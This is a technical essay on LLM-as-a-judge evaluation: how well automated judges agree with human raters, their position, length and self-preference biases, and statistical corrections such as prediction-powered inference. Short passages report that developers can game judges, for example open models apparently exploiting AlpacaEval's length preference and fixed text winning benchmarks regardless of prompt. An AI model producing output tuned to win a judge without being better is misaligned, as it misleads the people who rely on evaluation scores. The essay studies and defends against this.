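Gao and colleagues therefore tested how well judges ranked pairs of models with similar Arena scores, using only pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap, so that the human order was clear. Their measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was about 0.75 across all 18 models, which means that seven out of eight pairs were in the right order. For models within about 40 points of each other, it fell by 0.25 to about 0.50, or three out of four pairs. A 40-point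 lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, so one-sided errors like those in the example can reverse the order of models this close.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) later compared automated benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025, using 23 models. All the benchmarks correlated less well with Arena than they had at their release. The last column below is calculated from the paper's scores for the ten highest-ranked models in Arena.

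| Benchmark | Correlation, all 23 models | Correlation, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| AlignEval, with Claude's verdicts | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Correlations tend to fall when the range of quality narrows, and figures based on ten models are very uncertain. Even so, these figures give little reason to trust the benchmarks to rank the best models. Arena-Hard, for example, ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash third and Qwen2.5 72B fourth of the 23 models, while Arena ranked them ninth and tenth.

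The results also raise doubts about how much the judges contributed. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers follow instructions such as formatting rules, yet it correlated with Arena at 0.92. A benchmark can therefore closely match Arena's ranking while measuring something much narrower than what people like.

AlignEval, in the second row, ranks models by how well they judge answers instead of by the answers they write. Liu and colleagues proposed it based on their finding that models whose answers GPT-4o preferred also tended to agree with GPT-4o's verdicts as judges. Across 15 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts after Liu and colleagues discarded the roughly half of comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Without this filter, the correlation was 0.79.

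AlignEval tests a new model by having it choose between answers in 2,671 fixed pairs and comparing its choices with those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No outside judge has to read the new model's output, so each test costs nothing in judge fees, compared with about $20 on Arena-Hard.

The method is easy to game, though. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to judge well without improving its answers. The choice of reference judge also affects the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when Claude's verdicts were the reference. When GPT-4o's were used instead, it ranked tenth and an earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second. Averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation with Arena to 0.95. It also makes cheating harder, because the model must follow instructions as well as judge. AlignEval may be useful to developers as a cheap check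 on their own models, but it is too indirect for a public ranking.

### When people disagree with each other

All of these measures treat human verdicts as the standard, but people disagree about many open-ended outputs. In MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chat answers, the alpha for agreement between people was only 0.28. Omar and colleagues found values below 0.2 on most of their preference data sets, which also covered generated images, video and speech.

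A common solution is to combine several people's labels into a majority vote or a median and treat the result as correct. This makes a judge look better than individual people. In the earlier example, each person picks the popular answer 90% of the time, and two people agree 82% of the time. A majority of three picks the popular answer 97% of the time. A judge as good as one person agrees with that majority 88% of the time, six points more than two people agree with each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports higher agreement between judges and the human majority than between individual people, and warns that, for this reason, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

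He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, make a fairer comparison using ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. They leave out one person at a time and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others, so that people are also scored against a combined label. On all three tasks, the best judge from the original study agreed with the combined label less than a person did. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

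He and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they don't. Nearly half of the descriptions of code changes were in the second group, which a single overall figure would hide. But results on disputed items can be misleading, because selecting items on which particular raters disagreed lowers those raters' agreement with each other but not necessarily with a judge. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to beat people at rating how well a summary covered the code. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

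A judge that always sides with the majority can also distort a ranking. If 60% of people prefer model A's answer to model B's on each of 100 prompts, A's win rate among people is 60%, a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. This judge would give A a win rate of 100%. It is ideal by Calderon and colleagues' measure, since no individual can match the group better, but it greatly overstates A's lead.

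For a ranking, it is better if the judge gives a probability, as AlpacaEval's does. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the judge should give it a 0.6 probability of winning. Researchers can check this even when each comparison has only one vote, by collecting all the comparisons in which the judge gave an answer about a 60% chance of winning and seeing whether people chose that answer about 60% of the time.

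When people hardly agree with each other, a judge can pass a replacement test by answering at random. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, this sometimes happened when the people's alpha was below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, researchers can try clearer instructions or better-qualified raters, but the disagreement may also reflect real differences in what people want.

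In that case, researchers can test the judge separately on each group of people. Omar and colleagues did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when all the raters were pooled. Of these, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latino raters. The separate tests require at least three ratings of each item from every group, so they are practical for a small validation set but not for a site like Arena, which collects one vote per battle.

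## Where do judges err, and what reduces the errors?

An automated judge may change its verdict when two answers swap places, give too much credit for length, favour its own answers, or accept false statements that it can't check. Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of position, and giving it correct reference answers helps a lot in catching false statements. Length bias and self-preference are harder to correct, because a longer answer, or the judge's own, may be better.

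### Answer order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders and gave the same verdict for 65% of them. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% of pairs and the first version of Claude on 24%. People might also struggle to choose between such similar answers, so order probably matters less in ordinary comparisons.

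Newer judges are more consistent on MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges in March and April 2026, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The median judge changed its verdict when the order changed on 9% of MT-Bench comparisons and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test in which only one of the two answers is correct. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

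The order in which a judge sees two answers still matters a lot when the answers are close. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries of about the same length, drawn from 200 science articles in The Guardian. Swapping the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The pairs whose verdicts changed were hardly more similar than the others, so a developer could not find them by looking for near-identical summaries.

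The favoured position also varies. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second in both. When the article came last, it picked the second in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. Position bias depends on the task too. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second of two summaries in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found only a small position bias in the same model. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its results on another.

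The usual remedy, counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers are swapped, loses little information, according to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026). On JudgeBench, four judges were correct on 60–69% of the pairs where they gave the same verdict in both orders. Where the verdict changed, their verdict from a single order was correct on only 47–51% of pairs, about the same as chance. The researchers could also partly predict these changes from the judge's internal activations during a single call. This might make the second call unnecessary, but only for someone with access to the activations.

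Zarei and colleagues made the judge's verdicts less dependent on the order of the summaries by letting it answer "equal" and having it assess the summaries on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44–65%. However, a judge that always answered "equal" would show no disagreement, and the study did not compare the verdicts with human preferences.

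### Length

To test whether judges favor padded answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two.

More recent judges still tend to choose longer answers on some tasks. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. They then set a target length of 10% of the article's, and a program returned each draft for revision until its word count was within a tenth of the target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

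Longer answers also ranked higher in a study of medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, after adjustment for which model wrote it.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, consider length bias a much smaller problem than it was in 2023. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, they found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was always below 0.011. Correlations this close to zero are puzzling, because if better models also write longer answers, even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. Norman and colleagues used only one set of judging instructions and warn against applying the result to other tasks.

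A judge that chooses the longer answer is not always wrong. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides an answer's appeal into the amount of information it contains, which grows with length, and qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Arena's voters also reward length, so a judge meant to predict their votes has a length bias only if it rewards length more or less than they do.

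### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's standard correction for length is a logistic regression, which Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's verdicts on each model. The log-odds that the model beats the baseline on a given prompt are

θ + φ × tanh(ΔL/σ) + ψγ

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. ΔL is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh flattens out, extra length has little further effect once an answer is already much longer. γ is the difficulty of the prompt, estimated once from all models, and ψ is how much difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

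After fitting θ, φ and ψ, the program sets the length term to zero on every prompt. It converts the remaining log-odds into probabilities and averages them to get the length-controlled win rate. Suppose θ is −0.1, φ is 0.5 and the model's answer to a prompt with γ = 0 is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.38, so the predicted win rate is 57%. Removing that term lowers it to 48%, so the model now loses to the baseline. Arena's style control works similarly on human votes.

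Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be brief or to go into detail. Its uncorrected win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 23% to 64%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena did not yet adjust its scores for style, so if the judge had rewarded length as much as voters did, the correction should have made the match worse. The judge had therefore probably rewarded length more than voters did. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the match with Arena was much weaker by April 2025.

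Correcting for length mostly helped proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that some open models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, since their developers may have used AlpacaEval as a target.

### The judge's own answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, while Claude gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The samples were too small to show whether the judges really preferred their own answers.

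A high win rate for a judge's own answers proves little, because the answers may be better. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the eight judges together also ranked Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Researchers have tried several ways to separate merit from bias:

| Comparison | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
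| The judge's rank for its own answer, against other judges' ranks for the same answer | The quality of the answer | Which judges are right |
| The judge's verdict on its own answer, against an answer key or independent verdicts | Wins the answer deserved | Whether the judge would make the same mistake about anyone's answer |
| The judge's votes for its own inferior answer, against its votes for another model's inferior answer | The judge's general tendency to make mistakes | Whether the two answers are equally bad |

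In Ansari and colleagues' comparison (first row), judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, Qwen3.8-27B by 0.3 places and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.9. The method inflates the average slightly, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. An average lift of about 1.07 places would be enough to produce the 1.22-place gap.

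Random errors could partly explain why the two Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Those answers usually ranked near the bottom, where a mistake is more likely to move an answer up than down. But GPT-5.6 Terra's answers ranked second overall, so random errors should have moved them down, and it still ranked them 2.2 places higher than the other judges did. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges' rankings were more accurate.

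*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison in the second row using tasks with objectively correct answers. Stronger models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but when their answers were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) extends the approach to open-ended outputs by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments from a panel of other language models, which may have their own biases.

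A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competing answer. They measured how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 38% and for other models' inferior answers with an average probability of 33%, so only the five-point difference counts as self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 23 points.

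Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Earlier studies of inferior answers therefore often reported poor judgment as self-preference. The result doesn't overturn the findings on medical answers, because Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older and smaller models.

Researchers also disagree about whether judges need to recognise their own writing to favour it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models trained to be better at recognising their own outputs also preferred them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the paper's news-summary experiments with their control, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. In the medical study, showing judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places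 to 1.15.

Familiarity may be enough to explain the effect. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when text is predictable to a judge model, the model rates it higher than people do. A model's own writing is likely to be predictable to it, and related models' writing may be too. Judges in the medical study ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though this figure includes the judges' own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies family preference with a cleaner design, in which judges never score their own outputs.

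Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. Removing the scoring criteria did not help either, as self-preference still averaged 1.26 places. A better remedy is to use judges from companies whose models aren't in the ranking, or to exclude each judge's verdicts on its own model family. A mixed panel also dilutes the bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's own verdict gives it an advantage of 2.9 places, which shrinks to less than 0.4 when averaged over eight judges.

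### Facts the judge cannot check

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can recognise correct answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

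The table shows each judge's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa and split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge and reference answer | Judge had been right | Judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no reference | 0.65 | 0.21 |
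| Qwen 2.5 7B, its own answer | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, human-written answer | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with people mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A human-written reference closed most of the gap between those questions and the ones they couldn't answer. On the questions each judge had got wrong, the small Qwen model with a human-written reference judged better than GPT-4o without one. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as the reference made its judgments worse, because it then graded other answers against that mistake.

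A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct, so somebody needs to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. In a separate test on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference, 0.46 with none, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, and 0.69 with human-written ones. Experts could therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own, which took about an hour per question and answer.

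### JudgeBench and current judges

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect, so judges could not rely on stylistic differences between models. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

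GPT-4o scored 56.6% and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for guessing, but a judge that guessed independently for each order of the two answers would be right both times in only 25% of cases. Overall, judging ability closely followed problem-solving ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, but on coding it solved 88% and judged only 64% correctly.

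Norman and colleagues ran newer judges on JudgeBench and compared the results with agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Matches people on MT-Bench | Picks the correct answer on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The five judges match human preferences almost equally well but differ by 30 points in how often they pick the correct answer. Agreement with voters is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise mistakes. GPT-4o scored higher here than in the original study because Norman and colleagues scored it more leniently, excluding ties and not requiring the right verdict in both answer orders. They also turned off extended reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might score differently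 with it on.

The best judges pick the correct answer in nearly all JudgeBench pairs, but the wrong answers in those pairs came from a 2024 model. When Tan and colleagues made new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Current judges would probably also be less accurate on pairs made from their own correct and incorrect answers.

### Accurate rankings from imperfect verdicts

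Errors on individual answers don't necessarily spoil a ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with answer keys and removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without seeing the key. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to its verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

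The reported rank correlations were above 0.9. When the judge compared answers, only 6–9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order on four benchmarks, but 20% were on the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself, and when it marked each answer as correct or incorrect instead, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. Comparisons were therefore much better than separate marks with this judge, although the reverse was true for one of the four weak judges tested.

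This is compatible with the results in *No Free Labels*, which concern verdicts on single answers, not rankings of models.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Even when Remeli and Hardt used only these comparisons, 84% of model pairs were still ranked in the right order. One reason was that some models kept writing after their final answer and repeated parts of it. Judges penalized this, and the models that did it also tended to be less accurate.

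An experiment confirmed that repetition affected the verdicts. In pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, OpenAI's o3 picked answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A cut that share to 29%, and adding repetition to B raised it to 81%. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

Adjusting for style and for preference towards the judge's own model family hardly changed the rankings either. The study is good evidence that biased judges can still rank models accurately on questions with correct answers, but it doesn't show that they can do so for advice or creative writing, where there is no answer key to check the rankings against.

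### When developers write for the judge

The penalty for repetition improved the ranking because repetition happened to correlate with lower accuracy. A developer could remove the repetition with a simple filter and win more comparisons without making the model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models designed to score well with the judge, so their correlations may not hold once developers start optimizing for its scores.

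Answers with no useful content have also earned high automated scores. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which long medical answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. Researchers have also achieved high win rates on automated benchmarks by submitting the same text whatever the prompt. A judge that has agreed with people about real attempts to answer the question may therefore still give high scores to text designed only to win. These results don't show that ordinary models with high scores are useless.

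Length control offers limited protection because it removes only the advantage that longer answers get. A benchmark's organisers can also enter useless answers to check that they lose, and read a sample of a model's winning answers whenever its score rises suddenly.

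## How can a few human votes correct many judge verdicts?

A developer can have people vote on a small random sample of the comparisons that a judge decides. The gap between the judge's win rate and people's win rate on that sample estimates the judge's bias. Subtracting that estimate from the judge's win rate on a much larger set gives a corrected win rate, which is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. But the method still needs a lot of human votes, since a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time reduces the number needed by little more than a third.

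### Why more verdicts don't remove bias

Extra verdicts reduce a judge's random error but not its bias. If people would prefer model A to model B in 55% of all comparisons and a judge picks A in 60%, 10,000 verdicts will give a narrow 95% interval of about 59% to 61%, which excludes the correct value of 55%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still be off by as much as 20 points, because its disagreements may all favour the same model. To guarantee that it ranks two models correctly when they differ by two points, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 99% of each model's comparisons.

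Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, a panel of m judges reduces random error only as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges would. With r at 0.5, 32 judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) warns that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. Adding judges also doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

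### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Most research on judges tries to make them less biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the alternative of accepting the bias and correcting for it statistically. The general method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses a small set of trusted labels to measure how a model's errors distort an estimate.

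For a win rate, let J be 1 when the judge picks model A and 0 when it picks B, and let H be the same for a human vote. A tie can count as 0.5. The judge decides N comparisons alone, and both the judge and people decide another n. The corrected win rate is

(average of J over the N comparisons) + (average of H − J over the n shared comparisons)

On average, the first term is A's win rate according to the judge, and the second is A's win rate according to people minus the judge's figure. Adding the two terms cancels the judge's figure and leaves the human win rate. This works for any judge, as long as the shared comparisons are drawn at random from the same population as the rest.

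Suppose a judge gives A 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400, people and the judge both give a verdict:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People pick A** | 186 | 30 | 216 (54%) |
| **People pick B** | 50 | 134 | 184 (46%) |
| **Total** | 236 (59%) | 164 (41%) | 400 |

The judge's win rate on the shared comparisons is five points too high, so the corrected figure is 60% − 5% = 55%.

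Each of the two terms adds some random error:

variance = Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n

The difference H − J is −1 in 50 comparisons, 1 in 30 and 0 in the other 320. Its square therefore averages 0.20, and its variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. The total variance is 0.24/10,000 + 0.1975/400 = 0.00052, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The 400 human votes alone would give 54% with a standard error of 2.5 points.

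This is a small gain for 10,000 verdicts. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 480 human votes, so the judge has saved only 80 votes. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 400 shared comparisons, so even an unlimited number of extra verdicts would lower the standard error only from 2.28 to 2.22 points.

### Giving the judge less weight

The simple correction can make an estimate worse. When two models are level and the judge has no overall bias, the variance of H − J equals the share of comparisons on which people and the judge disagree. The variance of the human votes is 0.25, so a judge that disagrees with people more than 25% of the time makes the estimate noisier than the human votes alone would. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time for models with similar win rates. At 70% agreement, the standard error from 400 shared comparisons is 2.7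 points with the judge and 2.5 without it.

A later version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

(average human vote on the shared sample) + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the shared sample)

In the example, the judge gave A 60% of the large set but only 59% of the shared sample. The shared sample was probably slightly unfavourable to A, so the human figure of 54% is probably a little low. The weight λ determines how much of that one-point difference to add to the human figure. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves the human figure unchanged.

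The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's:

λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(J)]

Here the weight is about 0.58, so the estimate becomes 54.6%. Its standard error is 2.0 points, about the same as from 610 human votes alone. A useless judge would get a weight near zero. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that, with the best weight and a large enough sample, the interval is never wider than the one from human votes alone.

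Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can increase the effective number of human votes by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge and people each favor the two models equally often, ρ is twice their agreement rate, minus one.

| Agreement rate | Correlation | What 400 human votes are worth, at most | Share of human votes saved |
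|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 480 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 625 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,110 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,110 | 81% |

The judge always saves less human work than its agreement rate suggests, because guessing alone could produce 50% agreement and the saving depends on the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human votes. The saving is smaller still when one model is much better. If people and the judge each pick A 80% of the time and agree on 80% of comparisons, the correlation is only 0.375, and 400 human votes combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most about 465 human votes alone. If people preferred A in 89% of comparisons, a judge that picked A at random 89% of the time would have no bias and would agree with them about 80% of the time, but it would save no human work.

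### The saving on Arena's votes

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied the weighted method to 16,000 Arena battles between 20 models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They estimated Bradley-Terry scores using only a few of the human votes and compared them with the scores from all the votes. To use the judge, they added its verdicts on all the battles to the fit and subtracted its verdicts on the battles whose human votes they had used, both with weight λ.

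Adding the judge's verdicts made the human votes as informative as 20–25% more votes would have been, and brought the ranking closer to the one from the full data. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. The formula predicts a gain of about 20–25% for a judge that agrees with people on 70–72% of evenly split comparisons.

Other studies have found similar savings. According to Dorner and colleagues, in earlier tests on language models the method rarely increased the effective number of human labels by more than 50%. In 2018, researchers tried essentially the same correction with automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the gain was about 10%.

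### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

Another method comes from medical screening, where a test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. For a judge, the two error rates are the shares of model A's wins and losses that it reverses, a and b. As in the earlier formula, the judge reports a win rate of p = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b, where w is the true one. Solving for w gives the corrected win rate:

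w = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the earlier example, the judge reversed 30 of A's 216 wins and 50 of A's 184 losses, so a is 13.9% and b is 27.2%. The corrected win rate is (0.600 − 0.272)/(1 − 0.139 − 0.272) = 55.7%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for this estimate. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + w²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − w)²b(1 − b)/n₀] / (1 − a − b)²

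where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wins and losses in the human sample. The standard error in the example is 3.4 points, which is worse than the 2.5 points from ignoring the judge. The division by 1 − a − b, which is 0.59 here, magnifies every error in the other quantities. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the unweighted form of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method.

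When two models are evenly matched and a and b are equal, the error-rate method beats human votes alone only if the judge agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena battles between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1 mini's win rates for six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the method to beat human votes alone.

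The method's advantage is that it can use human votes from a set with a different win rate. Suppose the 400 shared comparisons were old ones in which A won 70%, and A now wins 55% because it faces stronger opponents. If the judge's two error rates haven't changed, the error-rate method will still give 55% on average. The simple form of prediction-powered inference will give 61%, because it assumes that the judge's overall bias is the same in both sets.

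A judge's error rates can differ from model to model, so measuring them once and reusing them for every new model, without new votes, may give wrong corrections. Suppose a judge reverses 15% of wins and 15% of losses for most models, but only 10% of wins and 20% of losses for models from its own family. If a model from that family wins 50% of its comparisons, the judge's verdicts will give it a 55% win rate. Correcting with the usual 15% rates gives (0.55 − 0.15)/0.70 = 57%, which increases the bias from 5 percentage points to about 7.

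Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The benchmark's answer key shows which marks are wrong. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

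| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates shared by both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error rates measured for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

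In biology, Gemma was actually ahead, but the estimate using shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with the true value well outside the interval. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's: 1 − a − b was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and a value near zero means that the marks contain almost no information. Weighted prediction-powered inference found the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. The method is right on average but can still miss in a single sample.

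The mathematics result is a further warning, because the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models there. Fiedler treats checking for such a difference as necessary but not sufficient, since even a small remaining difference can create a false winner when two models are nearly equal. The check also requires human labels for every model, which undoes much of the reduction in human labeling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the error-rate approach that allows error rates to vary by kind of output.

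### The factor-of-two limit

People most want a cheap judge for evaluating new models, but these may be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this case, under certain conditions, combining human labels with the judge's verdicts can't work better than using twice as many human labels alone, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Let s be the model's true score, meaning the share of its answers that people accept or the share of its battles that it wins. Let g be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with people. The theorem states that

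if 0.5 ≤ g ≤ s, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2. On questions with two possible answers, g is the judge's accuracy and s is the model's, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with people on a share s of answers, the share that people accept. The theorem covers judges that agree with people no more often than that. Suppose people would accept 900 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 900. At best, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is then 0.44, which makes each human label worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

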